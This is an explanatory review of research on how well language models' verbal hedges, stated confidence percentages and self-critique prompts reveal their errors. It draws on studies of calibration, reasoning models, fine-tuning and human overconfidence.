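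Faithfulness scores can't settle that either. In *MetaFaith*, a model's faithfulness was only weakly related to how well its intrinsic confidence matched its accuracy.

The measure can also penalise a reasonable reply. When the team asked GPT-4o-mini who wrote *The New Troy*, it replied that the author was uncertain and that the title might refer to various works. Nearly all its further replies were the same. The method treated "the author is uncertain" as a claim in which the model had full confidence, then marked the reply as unfaithful because it sounded unsure. A person would probably conclude from the same replies that the model lacked the answer and that its wording made this clear.

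### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps often include phrases like "wait" or "let me check", which readers could naturally take as signs of real doubt. Gani and colleagues scored the wording of such steps in seven models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, expert questions from many fields, legal problems and multi-step puzzles. Their main comparison across all five datasets covers two of the models.

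The wording sounded less confident on harder questions, but accuracy fell much more. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 62.8% of the mathematics problems right and 6.3% of the expert questions, while the score for how confident its reasoning sounded fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

The team estimated intrinsic confidence using token probabilities, a combination of those probabilities with internal activations that carries earlier doubt forward, and the sampling of continuations described earlier. The conclusions depended on the method. DeepSeek-R1-8B had more faithful wording than QwQ-32B by the first two methods, with average scores of 0.78 and 0.77 against 0.76 and 0.73. By sampling, QwQ-32B scored slightly higher, at 0.67 against 0.66. The correlation between how sure a whole chain of reasoning sounded and the model's estimated confidence was 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with sampling.

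The high correlation is hard to interpret because token probabilities partly reflect how predictable the wording is. Sampling tests whether the model would take the same step again, which is closer to what people usually mean by confidence.

These scores also need a different baseline, because always sounding certain no longer gives a score of 0.5. Reasoning models use a narrow range of confidence, so Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range each model used. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model in the study, sounded almost completely sure on the mathematics problems and was highly confident by the activation-based measure. It scored 0.91 without having to vary how sure it sounded.

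Reasoning training had a clearer effect. The team compared the same Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained on long reasoning texts. On the science questions, the trained version sounded much less sure, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.96 for the original, but its intrinsic confidence stayed above 0.9 by the activation-based measure. This is the clearest case so far of a model learning to write hesitantly as a style without becoming less confident.

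Prompting did not fix the mismatch. The team tried the most successful kind of prompt from *MetaFaith*, along with a request to express confidence based on the model's own perception. Answers became more accurate, but the average faithfulness score barely changed under any of the three estimators. A prompt that improves hedges in a chat model should therefore be tested again before anyone uses it with a reasoning model. But these scores cover only the written reasoning, and the final answer may use quite different wording.

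### Urgency, audience, language and topic

Hedging can also change with how forcefully the user asks, which has little to do with the chance of error. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's experiment, tested three small commercial models on 50 factual and 50 subjective questions. Each question appeared on its own, with a friendly invitation to add caveats, or with a demand for a straight answer: "No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." A judge model scored the hedging from 0 to 4.

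On subjective questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work, the average score was 2.38 with the invitation and 0.43 with the demand. On factual questions, it fell from 0.81 to zero. None of the 150 replies to the demand on factual questions contained a detectable hedge, so their wording could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment was small and ran each prompt only once. A human rater gave the same score as the judge on 67 of 100 sampled replies. The demand also banned qualifiers outright, so the results do not separate the effect of urgency from that of a plain instruction to stop hedging. Most of the factual questions were easy, like the boiling point of water, and the study did not measure correctness, so it can't show whether the lost hedges would have been useful. But it is reasonable to conclude that a user who demands a straight answer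 should not infer anything from the confident tone of the reply.

In one reply to a request for a straight answer on whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then added that this was misleading because it had removed the qualifiers on request. Anyone who scored only the opening sentence would have missed this doubt.

How often a model adds a caveat also depends on who appears to be asking. Sadi and colleagues asked their models 50 harmless safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The models included a safety caveat in 90.8% of replies to an anonymous user, 89.6% of replies to a self-described pharmacology researcher, and 99.2% of replies to someone who claimed to be a patient with a new prescription. The mention of a prescription may itself have invited caution, though the facts about bleach are the same for all three users.

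Language affects how readers understand a hedge. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give lower and upper bounds for the confidence expressed in 80 answers per language. The average range was 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Readers of Italian and Hindi gave comparatively high figures to the least certain phrases, and readers of Japanese gave low figures to the most certain ones. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases, and native speakers did not check all of them beforehand, so some of the gap may come from the phrases themselves. Still, a developer who uses English readers' estimates to set the meaning of "probably" can't assume that readers of a translation will infer the same confidence.

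The same team tested 23 versions of open models and found that confidence was generally best calibrated in English, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. This result averages across percentages and internal measures as well as hedges, but it suggests that a model that passes a hedging test in English needs to be tested again in the language people will use.

The topic can change a model's wording even when the probability stays fixed. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of sampled probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system and had them describe each forecast with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The scenarios included floods, cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations. Models usually chose the same phrase when a prompt was repeated, but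 stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher probabilities, and the scenario alone could affect how well the phrases matched the probabilities.

The prompt contained the probabilities, so this task did not require self-knowledge. When the researchers supplied summary figures, which the models otherwise had to work out from the samples, the scenario mattered less, but the phrases still matched the numbers poorly. They conclude that the models have difficulty putting the number into words. If so, even a model that accurately estimates its own confidence could choose a misleading hedge. Most of the nine models were small, but they included GPT-5.4.

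### When hedges become usable

The strongest evidence that requested hedges can reveal errors comes from Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They asked models short factual questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. A small program trained on human ratings scored each answer's confidence from its wording. The table shows the AUROC of those scores on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions.

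| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

All ten models improved with the request, and for some, nearly useless wording became a fair signal of error. But GPT-5 remained close to chance while the two smaller GPT-5 models did well, so general ability is a poor guide to whether a model's hedges are informative. Results also depend on the question set. With the request, GPT-5-mini scored 0.81 on SimpleQA but only 0.60 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.

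The two teams measured different things, which may explain why these figures seem to contradict the 2024 results even though Tao and colleagues modelled their request on Yona and colleagues' request. For example, a model might hedge whenever a question concerns an obscure person. Those hedges would help to find errors, because models often get obscure people wrong, even if they matched the model's intrinsic confidence poorly on individual answers. Tao and colleagues also used newer models and a different scoring method. In a test against human ratings, their scoring program was typically off by about 7 points out of 100, compared with 17 to 20 for the earlier judge method. The test was favourable because it kept only the 1,622 of 10,000 expressions on which enough raters roughly agreed.

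Refusals make the AUROC figures harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues counted a reply such as "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, refuses the other 30, and never hedges. If refusals count as failures, its AUROC is 0.75, although its wording doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Refusing is useful, but a reader deciding whether to trust "probably 1932" needs to know how well hedging predicts errors on the questions the model answered. Sadi and colleagues left refusals out, which is one reason not to compare their 0.56 directly with the figures in the table.

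Terranova and colleagues provide some support. They had found that written percentages were the worst-calibrated signal on multiple-choice questions, and they repeated the test on some of their models without the answer options. In the repeat, hedges did slightly better than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537. Both errors are very large, so both signals may be poor.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, can teach a model to hedge usefully without being asked. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the small model Qwen3-8B to each of 200 SimpleQA questions and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. They then trained the model on sentences whose hedges matched that variation. On NQ-Open, training raised AUROC with an ordinary prompt from 0.50 to 0.73, compared with 0.57 for the original model when asked to hedge.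 On the remaining SimpleQA questions, training raised AUROC only from 0.48 to 0.58, while the original model reached 0.66 when asked to hedge.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) also fine-tunes a model on hedged answers, but measures success by whether the hedges match the model's intrinsic confidence. Developers can pursue either goal with reinforcement learning too, by rewarding suitable hedges.

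The favourable results with prompts and fine-tuning come from questions with one short answer, where it is clear what a hedge applies to. In a two-page reply, one "possibly" might cover a date, the sentence around it or the whole argument. Someone testing hedges in long replies would need to split each reply into separate claims and assess each claim, because a model could hedge the safe claims and state the doubtful ones as fact.

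## Judging stated confidence

A percentage is easier to test than a hedge because nobody has to interpret its wording. But a model generates a percentage as it does any other text, by predicting what comes next. When a user asks how sure it is that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, the model writes "95%" without any record of how often its earlier answers at 95% were right.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models form an internal estimate of confidence while they answer, and retrieve it if they are later asked to state their confidence. This estimate explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could not.

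### Why the figures cluster near the top

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives an extreme example of overconfidence. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, although fewer than half of its answers were right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that more recent models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, routinely stated 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. How overconfident they appear depends on how their answers are marked, but even under a more lenient provisional marking, about half of the wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%.

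*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training that favors confident replies may raise the confidence figures that models give. Models also pick up the human habit of rounding. In that study, 91.4% of the figures that ordinary chat models gave on one task were multiples of five.

Numbers may also be a worse format for doubt than words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on short logical stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model has to say whether it is in the blue one, which the story leaves open. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The rating instruction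 is ambiguous, though, because a 5 could also mean the model was certain that the story doesn't settle the question.

Still, the ratings were very hard to change. The team found a few internal features that push the model toward words like "might" and tripled the features' strength on cases the model had got wrong. This corrected about 94% of the errors in wording and 30 of the 82 cases where the model should have said "I don't know", but only one of the 241 wrong ratings.

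Rewording the request may not help much either. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and every model was still overconfident when the researchers reworded the request.

### Easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. They used six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science trivia, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, reading comprehension, a set of ready-made answers, about half of them false, and a new set called LifeEval. Overall, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were right.

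The nine-point gap is an average of errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and on the ready-made answers. All but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

LifeEval varies the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. LifeEval compares this with the true probability from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

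Between the easiest and hardest versions, the chance of being right fell by 82 points, but stated confidence fell by only 46. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Subtracting nine points from every figure to correct the models' overconfidence would therefore leave the figures too high on hard questions and push them even lower on easy ones, where they were already too low.

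The five reasoning models in the study did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models, and their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150. But the difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its wording, since a one-year range is plainly harder to hit than a twenty-year range. A model that has misremembered a date may have no similar clue that it is likely to be wrong.

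ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen models, most of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test.

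Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and a model with that accuracy that stated the same confidence for every answer could score no better than 0.143. Gemini's stated confidence must therefore be higher, on average, for its right answers than for its wrong ones. The unknowable questions make this easier, because it is clear from the question itself that any answer is a guess.

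### What reasoning adds

The strongest evidence in favor of stated confidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families on six sets of questions. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, are identical throughout. This is probably a copying error, so some of the comparisons are in doubt.

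In the other three comparisons, the reasoning models fell short only on AUROC. The chat models had an advantage on that measure because the questions were multiple-choice. When a chat model's own answer was not among the options, the model tended to pick the closest one and lower its confidence from 95% to 85%. The drop in confidence helped identify errors, but the model would not have this clue on an open question.

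Discrimination usually improved along with ECE, though often by less. On TriviaQA, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the chat version, but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 compared with 0.769). A GLM model improved clearly on both, with ECE falling from 0.084 to 0.029 and AUROC rising from 0.675 to 0.777. Accuracy was about the same within each pair, so these gains did not come from getting more answers right. On the hardest non-mathematical questions, none of the reasoning models had an AUROC above 0.60.

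To find out which parts of the Qwen model's written reasoning helped, the team removed one element at a time, then had the model give its answer and confidence again. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning available to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
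| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Exploring alternatives and backtracking mattered most, while the model's reflections on its own confidence added little. This suggests that users could get a more informative confidence figure by having the model work through alternative answers before asking how sure it is.

Removing the hedges made calibration worse, so the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely, but it improved discrimination, so confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Without the hedges, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. The answers at 95% were mostly right, and those at 65% were mostly wrong.

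Chat models can also benefit from this kind of reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues gave the GLM chat model three examples to imitate, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796. But making reasoning models reason longer by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve their calibration.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that the benefit depends on the task. On competition mathematics, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.240, compared with 0.752 for the chat version. Higher accuracy alone could explain this drop, since accuracy rose from 9.7% to 65.7%. The chat version stated about 85% confidence on average, and if the reasoning version had stated 85% on every answer, its ECE would have been about 0.19. The rise in AUROC, from 0.695 to 0.813, is better evidence that its stated confidence had become more informative.

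On the factual questions in SimpleQA, the same reasoning model had a worse ECE than the chat version (0.702 compared with 0.623), and both had an AUROC of about 0.61. Across two factual sets, the reasoning model also left fewer questions unanswered (76 compared with 2,492), with little gain in accuracy. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 had a better ECE on SimpleQA than its chat counterpart, so worse calibration in reasoning models may mainly be a problem for smaller ones.

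### Missing or unreported information

Behind some uninformative figures there is a usable internal signal, and behind others only a weak one.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B's internal signals distinguished its right and wrong trivia answers better than its stated confidence did. The stated confidence was at or near the maximum for 97.7% of answers and had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities at the start of its reply had an AUROC of 0.701, and the best probe of its activations reached 0.837.

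*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers an explanation based on three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally, one direction (a weighted combination of those numbers) tracked how often the model got a question right, and another tracked the confidence it stated. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. The model's stated confidence can therefore change with almost no movement along the direction that tracks accuracy.

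When a prompt asked for both a solution and a confidence figure, the related directions became opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. The prompt asked for the figure first, so the model had no finished reasoning to draw on. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the evidence that reasoning helps, but it does suggest that asking for the figure after the solution is more sensible.

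Miao and Ungar slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the models know when they are likely to be wrong and fail to say so. They trained their probe on answers marked right or wrong, so it shows that someone with an answer key can extract the information, but not that the model could use it unaided.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces inflated stated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. The researchers replaced confident wrong answers with the correct ones and selected the cases where the model's confidence fell sharply. They then compared the activations before and after the replacement to locate the components.

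Overwriting the output of the ten highest-ranked components reduced one model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. The components therefore affect stated confidence, but the improvement could be mostly a uniform shift. If the model was right one time in five, it could have got an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16 by stating 20% confidence on every answer, right or wrong.

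Sometimes a model's internal signal of whether its answer is right is weak. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examined Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA. A probe of its activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, so even stated confidence that matched this signal perfectly would not have helped much in telling them apart.

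### Confidence and the decision to answer

Models do use their internal confidence, even when their stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness. In the same study, Gemma could decline to answer, and the researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern of activations associated with high confidence. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, and many of the additional answers were wrong.

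The team also compared stated confidence with confidence based on token probabilities. In all four models they analysed, each measure helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for the other. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

Two measures can both predict a model's tendency to answer but correlate weakly with each other if that tendency depends on more than one factor. Suppose it depends equally on how strongly the model favored one option at first and how good that answer looks on a second reading, and that these two factors are unrelated. A perfect measure of either factor would have a correlation of 0.71 with the tendency to answer, but the two measures would have no correlation with each other. If the first impression and the second reading overlap somewhat, the two measures will have a low but positive correlation.

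The activations fit this account. Those recorded just before the answer partly predicted both measures, and once the researchers controlled for them, knowing one measure hardly helped predict the other. They therefore treat both measures as partial readings of a richer internal state.

In a follow-up, Kumaran tested what stated confidence mainly reflects. Models answered questions, stated their confidence as a number, and then chose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In the four non-reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.20 AUROC. Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

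When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities, the rest still predicted the model's choice but was almost useless for predicting correctness. Stated confidence therefore probably measures how likely the model is to stand by its answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. The two are still related, since the non-reasoning models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every test, but stated confidence is a weaker guide to correctness than "95% sure" suggests.

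### Teaching a model to report its consistency

In a preregistered study, Cacioli tried to improve Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence through fine-tuning. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers to a question determined its confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer to each question, followed by that target.

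The first version failed because almost every training example ended with 95%, so the model learned to write 95% whatever the question. To avoid training the model on false answers, Cacioli had kept only the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right, and it had usually got these right all ten times. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the registered plan required the project to stop.

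Cacioli then departed from the plan and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501, so practice in writing percentages could not explain the gain.

The retrained model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so the figures sorted answers fairly well but were too extreme. Relabelling them as 22% and 77% would largely fix that. A more serious problem was that accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The result also comes from a single training run on one small model, so it needs to be repeated.

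The study's original ten-sample score has an AUROC of 0.999, but it counts correct samples, which requires the answer key. A user can only count how many samples agree, so this AUROC doesn't show how well repeated sampling would work for them. If a model gives the same wrong year ten times, it scores zero in the study even though its answers agree perfectly. Such errors could have been common, because the model got none of its ten attempts right on 36.5% of the training questions.

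### Choosing a signal

The choice between these signals depends on what the user needs and what each one costs.

| Signal | When to use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated figure | To decide which answers to check first, if a trial shows that wrong answers get lower figures | A few extra words per answer |
| Recalibrated figure | When the order is useful but the user needs a realistic probability | A batch of marked answers for each model and type of question |
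| Token probabilities | For short answers without written reasoning, if the service supplies them | Almost nothing per answer |
| Repeated sampling | When stated figures are nearly all the same and a mistake would be expensive | With ten extra samples, about eleven times the cost of one answer |

If a model is wrong one time in ten, collecting thirty errors in a trial requires marking about 300 answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against using stated confidence for fine distinctions when the scores cluster near the top of the scale or barely vary. If the trial shows that the scores vary with correctness, the paper recommends using them to rank answers, but not treating them as calibrated probabilities.

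A user needs a realistic probability for decisions such as whether an answer is worth checking. Platt scaling or a similar method, fitted to the marked batch, can turn stated confidence into such a probability with almost no extra computation per answer, but the hard-easy effect limits where the correction applies. A correction fitted to easy questions may even raise the confidence figures, which would worsen overconfidence on hard questions.

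Token probabilities become misleading once a model has written out its reasoning. Michael and colleagues point out that if the reasoning already contains "the answer should be C", the model will give C a very high probability when it writes its final choice, however doubtful the reasoning was.

Repeated sampling is especially expensive with reasoning models, because every sample includes a new chain of reasoning. Resampling only the answers with low stated confidence saves money, but if most stated figures are near 95%, it will miss most of the errors. Where token probabilities are usable, it is better to resample when stated confidence is high but the token probabilities are low. Even then, answers with serious consequences need a check against an outside source.

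## Judging reasons the answer could be wrong

Psychologists asked people for reasons they might be wrong long before anyone asked a chat assistant. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that people are overconfident because they settle on an answer and then think mainly of evidence for it. In two experiments, they had volunteers write the evidence down.

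In the first experiment, volunteers answered questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten questions and gave the probability that each choice was right. Before answering ten more, they listed every reason they could think of for and against each option and rated how strong each reason was. Their probabilities then came much closer to how often they were right, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they had put at 90% or more. They also got more questions right. *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, quotes 69.7% correct with the lists and 62.9% without.

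Because these lists covered both sides, they could not show which kind of reason had helped. In the second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only the reason against it significantly improved calibration. The improvement probably did not come from extra effort, because writing a supporting reason also takes effort and had no effect. The volunteers found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 asked to write contradicting reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones, and the researchers left those 11 people out of the main analysis.

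Better calibration does not mean that the reasons picked out the wrong answers. In the first experiment, people were more confident when they had stronger reasons for their chosen option (a correlation of 0.56), but their confidence was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it (0.00). Koriat and colleagues think that having to look for objections lowered confidence overall, but differences in confidence between answers still depended on the supporting evidence. That is close to a uniform shift, and it leaves open whether the stronger objections went with the wrong answers, which a reader of such a list would want to know.

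Asking people what they don't know may be a more selective way to reduce overconfidence. In one experiment by Walters and colleagues, 250 people answered ten questions normally and ten after listing either missing information or reasons for an option they had rejected. Listing missing information cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on topics where people were usually overconfident, and made little difference on other topics. The difference in effect between the two kinds of topic was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Listing reasons for a rejected option had no significant effect on either kind of topic.

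### A second estimate

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, found that averaging two estimates from the same person reduced error more when the person first thought of reasons the first estimate could be wrong. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events. About half then saw their estimates again and were told to assume that each was wrong, think of a few reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. The others made a second estimate without these instructions. Averaging the two estimates reduced error by 4.1 percentage points with the instructions and 0.3 points without them. About a quarter of the students who followed the instructions became less accurate.

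The second estimates were not reliably better than the first. Averaging the two helps because their errors can partly cancel out. If a bridge opened in 1932 and someone first guesses 1942, any second guess between 1902 and 1942 brings the average closer to the truth than the first guess was, even a guess of 1905, which is 27 years off. Averaging is of little use for many of the questions people ask a chat assistant, because answers such as names and diagnoses can't be averaged.

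The benefit of the instructions is also disputed. When White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data with a different measure of accuracy in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, the advantage over simply estimating again disappeared. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended their own measure but accepted that the result depends on which measure is used. Deciding whether the first estimate was too high or too low may also matter. In nine studies with 8,465 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) found that the benefit of averaging depends on whether people explicitly make that decision. They had suspected that asking for it could eliminate the benefit, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing*.

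### When more reasons backfire

Asking people for many ways an outcome could have been different can make them more certain of that outcome. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told them who had won, and asked for either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. Students asked for ten thoughts put the other side's chances at 24%, compared with 45% for those asked for two. Most of the students asked for ten found the task hard and did not manage that many. Sanna and colleagues think they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the war could have gone differently.

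A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. Writing a long list again increased the bias, except when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

These experiments concern hindsight bias, the feeling that a known outcome was bound to happen, and the one on the Gurkha war was small. The bias does not always appear, and *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) found little of it when people read about the results of psychology studies. Still, the work on long lists is a good reason not to assume that ten objections are better than two.

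### What would have to be true of a model

For the request to work on a model the way it seems to work on people, the model would need to have evidence against its answer that it did not use when answering. This is often plausible, because its training text includes both popular claims and criticism of them. But a model that has learned the wrong date for an event may have no such evidence.

The model would also need some equivalent of the difficulty people have in finding objections, which helps them judge whether an answer is right. It can write ten fluent objections to a correct answer with no visible sign of strain. A tester could instead check whether the same objection recurs when the model writes the list several times, but this substitute would itself need testing.

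Finally, if the model then gives a new confidence figure, that figure would have to depend on how good the objections are. Asking "could you be wrong?" hints that the user suspects a mistake, and the hint alone might shift every figure by the same amount.

### The case for "could you be wrong?"

Hills argues that this kind of question suits language models well. A model's first reply tends to give the popular version of a subject, even when its training text included the objections. The model also has to write an answer before it can evaluate that answer. A short follow-up that fits any topic could bring out the missing material, even if the user doesn't know what is missing, and it should keep working as models and their biases change.

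Hills gave three demonstrations with ChatGPT-4o in July 2025 and ran each more than ten times, with consistent results. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 produced comparable results.

- Stereotyped word pairing. The prompt told ChatGPT to assign either Sara or John to each of 14 words and add no other text. It gave all seven family words to Sara and all seven work words to John. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.
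- A fictional disease. ChatGPT answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that other researchers had invented, although one option was "I don't know or cannot answer". After the follow-up, the first reason it gave was that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. Hills then made up another disease, in case the first had got into the training data, and ChatGPT recognised that one as fictional too.
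- The choice-overload effect. This is the idea that people with too many options often fail to choose, or are less happy with their choice. ChatGPT's first reply described a famous experiment with jam but left out the evidence against the effect, which includes a meta-analysis of 50 experiments with an average effect of almost zero. The follow-up brought out failed replications, publication bias and the existence of critical meta-analyses.

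In each case the new material was relevant and would have helped a user. The fictional disease is the most impressive example because one true remark in the second reply undermines the entire first reply.

But all three examples start from answers with a known fault. For comparison, a tester could ask about a real but rare disease, or a psychological effect that has replicated well, and then ask the same follow-up question. If ChatGPT also suggested that the real disease might be fictional, that remark would not help users spot fictional ones. The examples also lack a neutral follow-up such as "tell me more", which might have brought out the controversy over choice overload just as well.

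The useful item in a list of criticisms can also be hard to find. ChatGPT put its remark about the fictional disease under the heading "Limited Clinical Data", and followed it with points about complex causes, genetic assumptions and missing context that would fit many medical answers. Hills recommends asking repeatedly until the model runs out of criticisms. On a set of moral dilemmas, the resulting list eventually included a preference for doing nothing, the bias that other researchers had found in models' answers, but it also included many other biases. Someone who did not already know which bias to look for could not have picked it out.

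### Controlled tests

Forecasting questions are a fairer test because nobody chooses them for a known fault in the answer. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of that year. One prompt was a premortem, which asks the forecaster to imagine that the outcome is already known and explain how it came about.

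The premortem improved Brier scores of around 0.22 by an average of 0.008. After correction for the number of prompts, chance could easily explain this improvement (adjusted p = 0.774). No prompt significantly improved accuracy in this main analysis, and two made it worse. A simpler secondary analysis found small improvements from three prompts, two of which asked how often similar events happen, but not from the premortem. Given the reported statistics, the premortem could still have a small benefit of up to about 0.02.

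The premortem also did not make the models more cautious. Their forecasts were 15.4 points away from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 under the plain prompt. A direct warning about overconfidence left this distance almost the same as under the plain prompt, at 13.7 points.

The wording may be partly responsible. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues used a combined prompt that told models to imagine both that the event had happened and that it had not. Koriat's volunteers did something similar when they wrote a reason on each side, and their calibration did not significantly improve. The second experiment also included two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and again no prompt reliably helped. However, in both experiments the models imagined outcomes before they gave a forecast, so neither directly tests a follow-up question about an answer the model has already given.

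Another way to make a model consider alternatives is to supply them. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, had nine models answer factual questions both freely and by choosing among the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. On the hard questions in SimpleQA, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037 when the model saw the options.

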